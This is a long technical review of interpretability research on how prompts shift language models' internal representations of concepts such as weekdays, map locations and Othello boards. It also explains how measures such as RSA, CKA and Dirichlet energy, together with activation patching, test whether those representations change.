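# How context changes concept representations in language models, and what this means for reasoning about changing facts

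## What a concept representation is and three ways it can change

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Inside the network, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, and researchers search those numbers for traces of concepts such as Monday, Paris or a black disc on a game board. Since 2022 they have repeatedly found orderly patterns. For example, the days of the week lie in a ring, and a simple formula can turn the numbers for a city into a rough position on a map. Many have concluded that a model builds a store of structured knowledge in training and uses it afterwards. That conclusion depends on what stays the same when the context changes, because the same word produces different numbers in different texts.

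### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a starting list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the older Llama 2 family, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers talk about distances and directions between activations.

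In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both steps take the token's running activation, called the residual stream, as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these computations. The weights stay fixed while the model reads a prompt, so a prompt can change only the activations. At each token, attention draws only on that token and earlier ones. In "the bank of the river", the model computes the activation at "bank" without information from "river", but the activation at "river" can reflect both words. The representation an experimenter finds therefore depends on the readout position, meaning the token and layer at which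 they read the activation.

A concept representation is the activation, or the average of several activations, that stands for a concept in a given context. To get one for Monday, an experimenter might run the model on twenty sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and average the activations at the word "Monday".

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the older account of how a concept appears in such an average, a concept corresponds to a direction. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that some concepts need more than one direction. A point on a map can be split into latitude and longitude, which vary independently, but a point on a circle can't be split that way, because its horizontal position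 limits its vertical position. The days of the week form a pattern, and Monday is identified by its place in it.

To look for either kind of structure, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads some property from the activations of a frozen model. They keep the probe simple because, as *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) explains, a powerful probe might compute the property itself, while a linear one can do little more than translate what the activations already contain. Even a good linear probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and observe the output. They may add a vector that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction (steering), or replace an activation with one from another run or token (activation patching).

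### The case for stable structured knowledge

*Context Is King* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of these patterns as a "stored world-model", a geometry fixed in training that the network looks up whenever a concept comes up. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) finds a similar view in earlier work, which treats concepts as stable geometric objects and contexts as operations on them. The evidence for this view is good, and some of it is causal.

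In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them in a row. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened on square C5 still erred only 0.02% of the time.

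The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and the best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. Next they edited the model's activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, let the model continue its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it), so the model was not just recalling familiar positions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and Llama 2, and concluded that all of them recover the board layout.

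Othello-GPT has only one task, though, and the board is all there is to know about that task. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a comparable representation in models trained on ordinary text. They gave the Llama 2 models the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines, and fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the end of each name. In the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variance in the location of places around the world and about 84% of the variance in the death years of historical figures, but only 36% for locations within New York City. More flexible probes were hardly more accurate. Adding a prompt that asked for the latitude and longitude also made little difference to the probes' accuracy, as one would expect if the model stored a map. Putting ten random tokens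 before the name made the probes much less accurate, which fits a stored map less well.

The map could also come from the probe rather than the model. If activations recorded only which country a place belongs to, a regression could learn a latitude for each country and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for the left-out countries. The probes tended to put these countries in the correct relative position but not the correct absolute one, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence for a real internal map. Their causal evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello. When they held a single time-sensitive neuron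 at different values, the model's prediction for the decade of a song, film or book changed. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later fitted curves and surfaces to the same kind of data in Llama 2 7B, which allows for shapes that a linear probe would miss.

The weekday ring is the tidiest example. Engels and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into sums of a few reusable parts, and grouped the parts that pointed in similar directions. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of the groups held the weekdays and the months in calendar order around a circle. To test whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They found a plane in which day number *α* sits at the point (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7), moved the activation at the day's name to the point for a different day,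 and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. However, a model can have the ring and still answer poorly. GPT-2 has one but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds months using ordinary base-ten arithmetic rather than by moving around the ring. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February. Patching the internal result of "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer "February". Patching the other way, from month questions into plain sums, made it output the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114 in this example)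 more than 60% of the time. This doesn't contradict Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the day or month named in the question. The model can use the ring to identify the starting day or month even if the addition happens elsewhere. A clear pattern in the activations is therefore poor evidence of how the model reasons with it.

### Steering along the ring

The most recent causal evidence for the ring comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also form a ring because the model gives most of its remaining probability to neighbouring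 days. Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99. Straight-line distances between the activations correlate less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

They then steered the model by moving the activation along the curve from Monday towards Thursday, and its answers shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Moving the activation in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. The outputs also strayed further from anything the model produces on its own, with an accumulated deviation of 0.93 for weekdays, compared with 0.34 along the curve. They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs, and the path they found followed the curve more closely than the straight line did.

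That is about as direct a link between a pattern and behaviour as anyone has shown in a language model, but it is limited evidence about stored knowledge. One reason is that the same method also worked on a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words that appeared only in the prompt, as a sequence of steps. The model can't have learned that grid in training, so a pattern can control behaviour without being part of the model's lasting knowledge.

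The other limit is that the curve may not be continuous. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the steering at layer 2, far from the output, and the model's behaviour changed in steps instead of smoothly. It barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the gaps between days encode time, with "very late on Monday" shifted towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found such a shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day moved the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. This evidence suggests the ring is better described as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues are cautious about the steps, because the output scores for the weekday names account for a large part of them and nobody fully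 understands why some regions of activation space are so insensitive to change. Weekdays are also discrete, and a concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Three claims inside one view

"The model has a stable map of the week" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The place claim is that a concept's representation, such as Monday's, stays in about the same region whatever the surrounding text. The contextual displacement is the vector from the representation's position in a neutral context to its position in another context. If the place claim is true, this vector is short.

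According to the relations claim, changes of context preserve relational geometry, the pattern of distances among a set of concepts. Monday's representation can move as long as its distances to the other weekdays stay the same. The ring that the weekdays form when a prompt contains nothing special about the calendar is an example of the pretrained structure that would be preserved.

The direction claim is that a fixed direction keeps its meaning across conversations. If a direction found by a probe separates true statements from false ones in one conversation, it should also separate them in the next, with the true statements on the same side.

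Simple geometric examples show how these differ. Adding the same vector to all seven days changes their positions but not the distances between them. Rotating the ring half a turn in its own plane also preserves the distances, but the direction that used to point from the centre to Monday now points to the opposite side of the week. Rearranging the days along dimensions that the old ring didn't use changes the distances, but a probe that reads the old dimensions still gives the same output.

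The place claim is the weakest of the three, and a strict version of it can't be true. Suppose the word "bank" ends a passage about a river and another about a loan. The model computes its next-word probabilities from the final activation at "bank", using the same weights both times. If the two activations were identical, the predictions would be too, and "mud" would be as likely to come next in the loan passage as in the river passage. A competent model therefore has to move its representation of "bank" between the two. Evidence of such movement shows only that the model took the context into account, not whether "bank" has changed its relations to "shore" or "lender".

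Weekdays in ordinary web text show that representations can move a lot while their relations to one another stay much the same. Gupta and colleagues took tens of thousands of 16-token excerpts that ended in a day of the week and found that the representations of any one day were widely scattered. The typical scatter was 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days, so the ring looks badly smeared on a plot of the raw activations. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clean clusters appeared, because most of the movement had been common to all seven days. The context had shifted the whole ring without rotating it, so the relations claim holds here even though the place claim fails, at least in part.

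When a concept's direction appears to reverse, the experimenter may only have given it the wrong name. Li and colleagues could not reliably read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with linear probes, whose error rates never dropped below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "opponent's", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding the resulting vectors to the activations changed the model's moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits. So the direction for "mine" is stable, but it marks black discs when Black is to move and white discs when White is. Anyone who had labelled it "black" would have seen it reverse at every turn.

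A redefined calendar illustrates all three claims. *Context Is King* uses prompts that declare a new order of the days, starting with Wednesday and Monday, to be the only valid one. If the full order is Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, and then Wednesday again, any two days that are neighbours in the ordinary week are three steps apart, which is the maximum distance in a ring of seven.

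The place claim predicts that Monday's representation stays close to where it was before the announcement. It may well move further, but any long preamble could shift all seven days, so a large shift wouldn't show that the new order had any effect. The relations claim predicts that Monday's nearest neighbours are still Sunday and Tuesday, even if the whole ring has moved. If they are Wednesday and Saturday instead, the model has formed a context-set structure, one that matches relations given only in the prompt. *Context Is King* reports that the declared order does replace the ordinary ring.

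For the direction claim, imagine a probe trained on ordinary sentences to separate correct statements about the calendar from incorrect ones. Under the new rule, the day after Monday is Saturday. If the direction still means "correct", the probe should now classify "the day after Monday is Saturday" as correct and the same sentence with "Tuesday" as incorrect. If it still classifies the "Tuesday" sentence as correct, the model may have ignored the rule, or the direction may always have tracked agreement with the ordinary calendar, which matched correctness in the training sentences. The model's answers help to decide between these explanations. If the model answers "Saturday" while the probe still favours "Tuesday", the model has followed the rule and the direction does not mean "correct".

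## How a change in representation is measured

Researchers need a numerical measure to decide whether redefining a calendar has put a model's representations of the weekdays into a new order. They use several measures, which test different claims, and each can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the claim it tests. Four items are enough to calculate these measures by hand.

In a simplified example, four items have the usual order A-B-C-D, with D linked back to A to form a ring. Before the prompt, their activations form a square in that order, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). The prompt then imposes the ring A-C-B-D. Afterwards, C is at (0, 1) and B is at (−1, 0), while A and D haven't moved. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the calculations are the same.

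### Displacement

The contextual displacement of an item *w* is a subtraction:

displacement(*w*) = activation of *w* in the new context − activation of *w* in the neutral context

In the example, A and D have a displacement of zero. B moves by (−1, −1) and C by (1, 1), so each of these two moves a distance of 1.41. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* uses "Thinking of the following concept:" plus the word as the neutral context, and compares it with prompts that bring up the word's category, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. For each word, it divides the length of the displacement by the length of the neutral activation, which allows comparison between models whose activations differ in size. It also measures the angle between the word's displacement and the average direction in which all the words moved.

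Both numbers test only the place claim. As with the weekday ring, rotating the whole square by 180 degrees would move each item in a different direction but leave the distances between them unchanged. To test the relations claim, researchers have to compare the items with one another.

### Distances among the items

Dirichlet energy takes a graph, meaning a list of which items are linked, and adds up the squared distances between linked items:

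*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation for item *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the graph links items *i* and *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The energy is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of linked items, counting each pair once. In the example, the imposed ring links the corners along the four sides of the square. Each side has a squared length of 2, so the energy is 8. The usual ring uses two sides and both diagonals. Each diagonal has a squared length of 4, so the energy is 12. The imposed ring fits better because its energy is lower. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this energy to track a model's activations as the model reads a long walk through a graph of ordinary words.

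Raw energy also falls when all the activations move closer together. Halving every coordinate in the example reduces the energies to 2 and 3, although the arrangement is the same. If all four items collapsed to one point, the energy would be zero for every graph. Park and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements after centring the activations and dividing them by their standard deviation, and got similar but noisier curves. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) divides the energy by the total over all pairs, linked or not. That total is 16 here, so the normalised energy is 0.50 for the imposed ring and 0.75 for the usual one. If all pairs were equally far apart, any ring of four would score 0.67, because it contains four of the six pairs. That baseline changes with the number of items and links, so a normalised energy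 of 0.50 means something different for a larger graph. A paper on graph learning, *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026), likewise treats energy values as comparable only within one fixed evaluation protocol.

Distance correlation uses the graph distance of every pair, whereas energy uses only the linked pairs in its numerator. Lepori and colleagues compute distance correlation as the ordinary correlation between the straight-line distances among activations and the number of steps between the same items in the graph. (Statisticians use the same name for an unrelated test of dependence.) The correlation is 1.0 for the imposed ring and −0.5 for the usual one.

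Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, is close to this but uses only the rank order of the distances. *Context Is King* averages each item's activations over many prompts and subtracts the mean of all the items from each average. The distance between two items is then one minus the cosine of the angle between their results. The hypothesis supplies a template of expected distances. For a ring of *N* items, the template distance between positions *i* and *j* is the shorter way round, min(|*i* − *j*|, *N* − |*i* − *j*|). The RSA score is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the measured distances and the template. In the example, the measured distance is 1 along each side of the square and 2 along each diagonal. The template for the imposed ring has the same values, so the RSA score is 1.0. The template for the usual ring puts A and C far apart and A and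 B close together, and the score is −0.5.

Because RSA uses only the rank order of distances, a high score doesn't by itself show that the items form a closed ring. *Context Is King* also scores the same distances against a template for an open line, and compares the distance between the last and first items with that between typical neighbours. The square passes both checks. It scores only 0.45 as the line A-C-B-D, compared with 1.0 as the ring, and D and A are as close together as any other pair of neighbours.

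### Why a low score for the old order proves little

The templates for the imposed ring and the usual one have a correlation of −0.5, so any activations that match the imposed ring perfectly must score −0.5 on the usual one. The second RSA score therefore contains no new information, and is not a separate finding that the old order has gone. The same is true of the redefined week that starts with Wednesday, Monday and Saturday, whose template also has a correlation of −0.5 with the ordinary calendar's. Over all possible reorderings the correlation averages zero, so perfect matches with the new orders would produce a score near zero for the old order when averaged over random reorderings.

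The model might also keep both. Suppose it holds the usual ring in two dimensions and the imposed ring in two others. The scores then depend on the relative size of the rings:

| Activations | Energy, imposed | Energy, usual | RSA, imposed | RSA, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed ring only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Both rings, same size | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both rings, usual one twice as large | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.87 |
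| Usual ring only | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

An RSA score of zero doesn't show that a structure is absent. If the usual ring is twice the size of the imposed ring, RSA for the imposed ring is zero even though a perfect copy of it is in the two dimensions that the usual ring doesn't occupy.

A better test of rearrangement is to measure the same items in both contexts. *Context Is King* did this with the weekdays in Google's Gemma-31B. In the context with a scrambled order, RSA was 0.84 for the scrambled order and −0.04 for the natural one. In the context with the natural order, RSA was −0.10 for the scrambled order and 0.87 for the natural one. If the researchers had only attached new labels to a fixed arrangement, both contexts would have given the same pair of scores.

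### Comparing models

RSA and energy need a hypothesis about the right arrangement. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations directly. For each set, the researcher centres the activations and makes a table of the dot products between every two items. If *K* and *L* are the two tables and ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, then

CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / √(⟨*K*, *K*⟩ ⟨*L*, *L*⟩)

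Rotating or uniformly rescaling either set doesn't change CKA, and the two sets can have different numbers of dimensions, so CKA can compare models that share no coordinates. However, the dot products of items with themselves can easily inflate CKA, even though they contain no information about relations between items. In the example, the two squares, before and after the prompt, get a CKA of 0.5, all of which comes from these dot products. An unbiased version of the formula leaves them out, corrects for the small number of items, and gives −0.5.

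*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* uses the unbiased version, then shuffles the items 200 times to find the scores that arise by chance. It sets a threshold near the top of those scores, subtracts it from the real score and rescales the result. Any real score below the threshold counts as zero. As a further check, it randomly swaps words among the prompts, which keeps the words and their positions but destroys the match between context and meaning.

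CKA tests the relations claim when it compares two sets of representations from one model in two contexts. A high CKA between two models in the same context shows only that the models arrange the items alike. The context may have rearranged the items in the same way in both models, or in neither.

### Shared offsets and small samples

The activations in a language model tend to share a large component, which makes them all point in roughly the same direction. In *Context Is King*, the average cosine between two days was almost the same for neighbours in the imposed order (0.986) as for neighbours in the natural one (0.979). Adding (10, 0) to all four activations in the example puts A and B, which are opposite corners of the square, in exactly the same direction from the origin. Without centring, RSA then falls to zero for both rings. Subtracting the mean restores the values of 1.0 and −0.5.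 Energy and distance correlation don't have this problem, because they depend on differences between activations, so the offset cancels.

Centring can't make up for having too few items. There are 24 ways to put four labels on the corners of a square, but they form only three different rings, because a ring is the same from any starting point and in either direction. Random labels would score a perfect 1.0 one time in three, so the result in this example could never be statistically significant. Seven weekdays allow 360 different rings, and twelve months allow almost 20 million.

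To estimate the role of chance, *Context Is King* keeps the real activations, shuffles which item each belongs to, and recomputes RSA 2,000 times. This preserves the common direction and all the angles but breaks any link with the imposed order. No shuffle reached the observed score for the concepts with twelve items, and at most 0.8% did for those with seven. The paper also ranks all 5,040 orders of the weekdays by their fit to one set of activations and reports that 15 orders, including the imposed one, tie for first. That count can't be exact, because rotating or reversing a ring of seven gives 14 equivalent orders, so ties must come in multiples of 14. Still, the imposed order is clearly at or near the top.

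### Pictures of the top two components

Many papers show their evidence as a two-dimensional plot made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two components leaves out all the others. In the case above with a usual ring twice as large, it would show only the usual ring. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Llama 3.1 8B a scrambled week as a series of neighbouring pairs. The usual ring occupied the first two components and the new one the third and fourth, so anyone who looked only at the first two would have concluded that the model ignored the prompt.

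A plot can also make a structure look stronger than it is. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model walks around a ring of sixteen words and measured a version of Dirichlet energy that adjusts for how many links each item has. For such a ring, this energy is 0.08 if the items form a perfect circle and 1.07 if all pairs are equally far apart. After 1,400 tokens the plot showed the ring clearly, but the energy had risen from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076. Kowalyshyn and colleagues present the change as a sign that the geometry was forming, but by their definition a rise means that neighbours had moved apart relative to the other items. Both values are also much closer to the value for equal distances than to the value for a circle. The ring in the plot is probably a modest part of the total variation.

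Even when the plot and the energy agree, they aren't independent evidence. Park and colleagues proved that if activations have the lowest possible energy for a graph while still spreading out in several dimensions, their first two principal components will reproduce a standard drawing of that graph.

A correct arrangement also doesn't show what produced it. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) assigned sixteen random vectors to the points of a grid and added to each the average of its neighbours. One round of this was enough to make a grid appear in the plot. The same procedure works exactly for the four items. If their activations start out unrelated, all equally far apart and at right angles, the normalised energy is 0.67 for any ring. Adding to each activation the average of its two neighbours in A-C-B-D produces a perfect square,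 with an energy of 0.50 and an RSA of 1.0. Attention heads that copy information from the previous word could do this automatically during a walk, because the previous word is always a neighbour. The geometry would then be a by-product, and we could not use any of the scores to distinguish it from a map that the model uses.

### Where to read the activation

A score also depends on the readout position. In the redefined-calendar prompts of *Context Is King*, the activation at the day's own name still had the natural order, while the activation at the end of the question had the imposed one. Both readings are correct, so a paper that reported only one could support either conclusion, depending on the position it chose. The end of the prompt is a sensible position for studying the answer, because the model computes its next word from there. But the question itself might create the pattern,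 since some of the prompts asked what comes so many steps after a given day. *Context Is King* repeated the measurement with prompts that only mentioned the day or put it in a short story, and in Gemma-31B the imposed order still scored higher than the natural one, by 0.52 and 0.46.

Reporting only the best of 32 or more layers overstates the result. *Context Is King* measured every layer, found a broad plateau of high scores late in the network, and then used the layer three quarters of the way through for every model and concept. That layer scored 0.86 in Gemma-31B, compared with 0.88 for the best layer, and 0.80 in Alibaba's Qwen-27B, compared with 0.91. Park and colleagues show rings from a different layer in each of several models, and for Llama 3.2 1B they use the second and third components. The rings are there, but searching over layers and components makes them weaker evidence than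 rings found using a layer and components chosen beforehand.

Lepori and colleagues also selected for a good score by choosing the context length at which each model's distance correlation was highest. This was fair for their purpose, because they wanted to know whether models can use such a structure and so needed to test each model where it was most likely to have one.

### From reading to intervening

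To test the direction claim, researchers train a probe in one context and apply it in another. Before the prompt in the example, the direction (1, 1) separates A and B from C and D. Afterwards, it separates A and C from B and D, so its meaning has changed. The direction (1, −1) separates A and D from B and C both times. A probe along the second direction therefore still works after the rearrangement, while a probe along the first does not, so a change in relational geometry doesn't show whether a particular direction has changed meaning. For directions that separate true from false answers, researchers track the factuality margin, which is the gap between the probe's scores for the two.

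A probe's accuracy is informative only on data the probe wasn't trained on. With four items and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any grouping of the items perfectly, including a meaningless one. Success on new items or new contexts rules out this explanation, but it shows only that the information is present. Suppose the model's later layers use only the first coordinate of the square. A probe could recover both coordinates and the whole ring, but moving C or D up and down would never change an answer. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if a probe can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response.

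Activation patching can detect such a part. In the imposed ring, the item after A is C. An experimenter asks the model what follows A, but replaces the activation at "A" with the activation at "C" from another run. If the model reads the item from that activation and applies the imposed order, it will answer B. If it applies the usual order, it will answer D, and if the activation has no influence, it will still answer C. *Context Is King* ran this test on weekdays with two controls. The first replaced the activation with a random vector of the same length. This produced the expected answer only at the chance rate of 0.14, compared with 1.00 for the real activation, so disruption alone can't explain the effect. The second control wrote the activation one token away from the day's name. This also changed the answer in the early layers, but no longer did by about 45% of the model's depth.

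When the effect is partial, researchers put it on a scale. Kowalyshyn and colleagues compare the scores the model gives to valid next words under two competing graphs, and compute

patch effect = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

where "source" is the run that supplied the activation. If the preference for one graph is −2 without the patch, +3 in the source run and +2 with the patch, the effect is 4/5, or 0.8. Zero means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it transferred the whole preference.

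Patching replaces the whole activation, so it shows that the activation at that token and layer matters, but not that the ring structure matters. Park and colleagues came closer to testing the geometry. They changed only the first few principal components of the last word's activation, to match those of a different word in the graph, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On a ring graph, the top prediction was a neighbour in 61% of cases when they changed two components and 77% when they changed three, compared with 20% for a null edit and 17% for a random vector. They call the method rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the prediction.

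Steering changes the activation along a single chosen direction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring contexts from the average in grid contexts, then added multiples of the difference to activations in new ring contexts. This shifted the model's predictions part of the way towards the grid. Adding a random vector of the same length had almost no effect, nor did adding a difference computed after shuffling the "ring" and "grid" labels. The shuffled difference is the stricter control because it is computed from real activations in the same way, with only the labels changed.

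All these interventions test the model on the task that produced the structure, such as naming the next word in the walk. A representation can have a causal role in that task and still be useless in another. Lepori and colleagues therefore call a representation "flexibly deployable" only if it also has a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

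## How far ordinary context moves a concept

Prompts that redefine the calendar are unusual. In most texts, the surrounding words only bring out a particular sense of a word, a topic or a mood. Researchers measured how such contexts change a word's activation years before anyone tried prompts that reorder the days of the week.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh averaged the cosines between each word's activations in at least five different contexts. An average of 1 would mean that context made no difference. But activations share a large common component, so this average has to be compared with a baseline, the average cosine between random words. In GPT-2, the baseline was about 0.6 in the middle layers and nearly 1 in the last layer. If the baseline is 0.99, a word whose own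 average is 0.95 varies a great deal with context.

With that baseline subtracted, a word's similarity to itself across contexts tended to fall from layer to layer in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" varied the most, even though they hardly have separate senses. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its representation more than its number of meanings does, and that the models don't simply assign each word one of a short list of senses.

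The best-known figure from this work is that a single fixed vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations. If activations have an average cosine of 0.6, one direction should account for around 60% of their squared length, but the unadjusted figure for GPT-2 was only about 30%, presumably because the calculation first subtracted each word's average. If so, the 5% means that a word's activations don't vary along a single line around their average. It doesn't measure how much of the activation the average itself accounts for.

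Later work found the common component in newer models too. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports it in Llama, with a spike in the last layers. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and finds the effect about 60 times stronger in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B than in the next model. The effect also depends on the text. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) found that activations lined up more closely when the preceding text was harder to compress. Raw cosines therefore can't be compared across models or kinds of text.

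### A thousand words in six prompts

Ethayarajh's sentences differed in every respect. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma used prompts that differ only in a short phrase. They tested 23 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet tuned as assistants, from six families and with between 0.4 billion and 32 billion weights. To study displacement, they put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt and into five others with an instruction to think of the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation involving it, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. Only the full stop follows the word, so the word's activation can reflect the whole prompt.

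A prompt moved different words by very different vectors, so no single vector describes its entire effect. In four models from different families, at three depths in the network, the first principal component explained only 7 to 15% of the variance in these displacements, and the paper concludes that no single direction dominates.

That conclusion needs qualifying because principal components describe variation around an average, and here the average displacement is large. The paper reports the mean squared angle between the displacements and their average direction, which corresponds to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about 90 degrees away. The share of a displacement's squared length that lies along the average direction is the squared cosine of the angle, or roughly 40 to 60%. So a prompt shifts all the words in a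 common direction and also moves each word in its own way by a similar amount. A single steering vector could reproduce only the common shift.

Some of the common shift may have nothing to do with meaning. The word follows a colon in the neutral prompt, but follows "of", "involving", "by" or "about" in the others. Because each prompt has only one wording, the experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about feelings from the effect of the particular sentence used.

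The movement that differs from word to word is partly predictable. The researchers compared it with each word's concreteness and density. Concreteness is a human rating of how far a word refers to something people can perceive. Density is the word's average similarity to other words in Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They chose the vocabulary so that the two properties were almost uncorrelated. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the four models.

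| Property and measure | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and length of displacement | −0.32 to −0.28 | −0.32 to −0.27 | −0.31 to −0.22 |
| Density and angle from average direction | −0.23 to −0.11 | −0.22 to −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.10 |
| Concreteness and length of displacement | −0.13 to −0.07 | −0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
| Concreteness and angle from average direction | −0.41 to −0.22 | −0.32 to −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.21 |

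Words in dense neighbourhoods move less, and concrete words stay closer to the average direction than abstract words do. Concreteness has no consistent relation to the length of the displacement, since the correlation changes sign between the early and late layers. All the effects are modest, and even the strongest correlation, −0.41, accounts for only 17% of the variance in ranks. Word frequency might explain part of the density effect, because the paper doesn't describe balancing the vocabulary for frequency.

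For the place claim, these results show that movement is general and partly systematic, but not whether it is large compared with the gap between two related words, which is the comparison that matters. A displacement can be larger than that gap and still be small compared with the whole activation, most of which may be the shared component.

### Predicting one model's displacements from another's

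The researchers also asked whether different models move the same words in similar ways. They set aside a fifth of the words and predicted how each would move in a target model, using Qwen2.5-7B as the source of information:

predicted displacement(*w*) = Σ *s*ⱼ · displacement(*j*) / Σ |*s*ⱼ|

Here *j* runs over the remaining words, and the displacements on the right-hand side come from the target model. The weight *s*ⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of *w* and *j* in Qwen. For example, if "carpet" and "road" move in similar directions in Qwen, the displacement of "road" in Llama gets a large weight in the prediction for "carpet" in Llama.

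In Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the predictions were better than chance at ranking the held-out words by how far they moved. They also pointed partly in the right direction after the researchers subtracted the average shift, so the common movement can't explain the success. When the researchers shuffled the weights or substituted random vectors, both scores fell to around zero. The models therefore agree to some extent on which words move alike. The method still needs Qwen's activations for the held-out word in both prompts, so it can't use the word alone to predict how it will move.

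*Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models*, an abstract of closely related work, suggests that this shared structure "may reflect something deeper about how meaning is organized". Overlapping training text is a simpler explanation. The researchers tested one version of it by comparing the models with Word2Vec and GloVe, which derive their vectors from which words appear near each other. The models' arrangements of the words agreed much better with one another than with either system. Simple co-occurrence therefore can't fully explain where the words are, but the test didn't cover displacements, and language models learn much more from shared text than co-occurrence.

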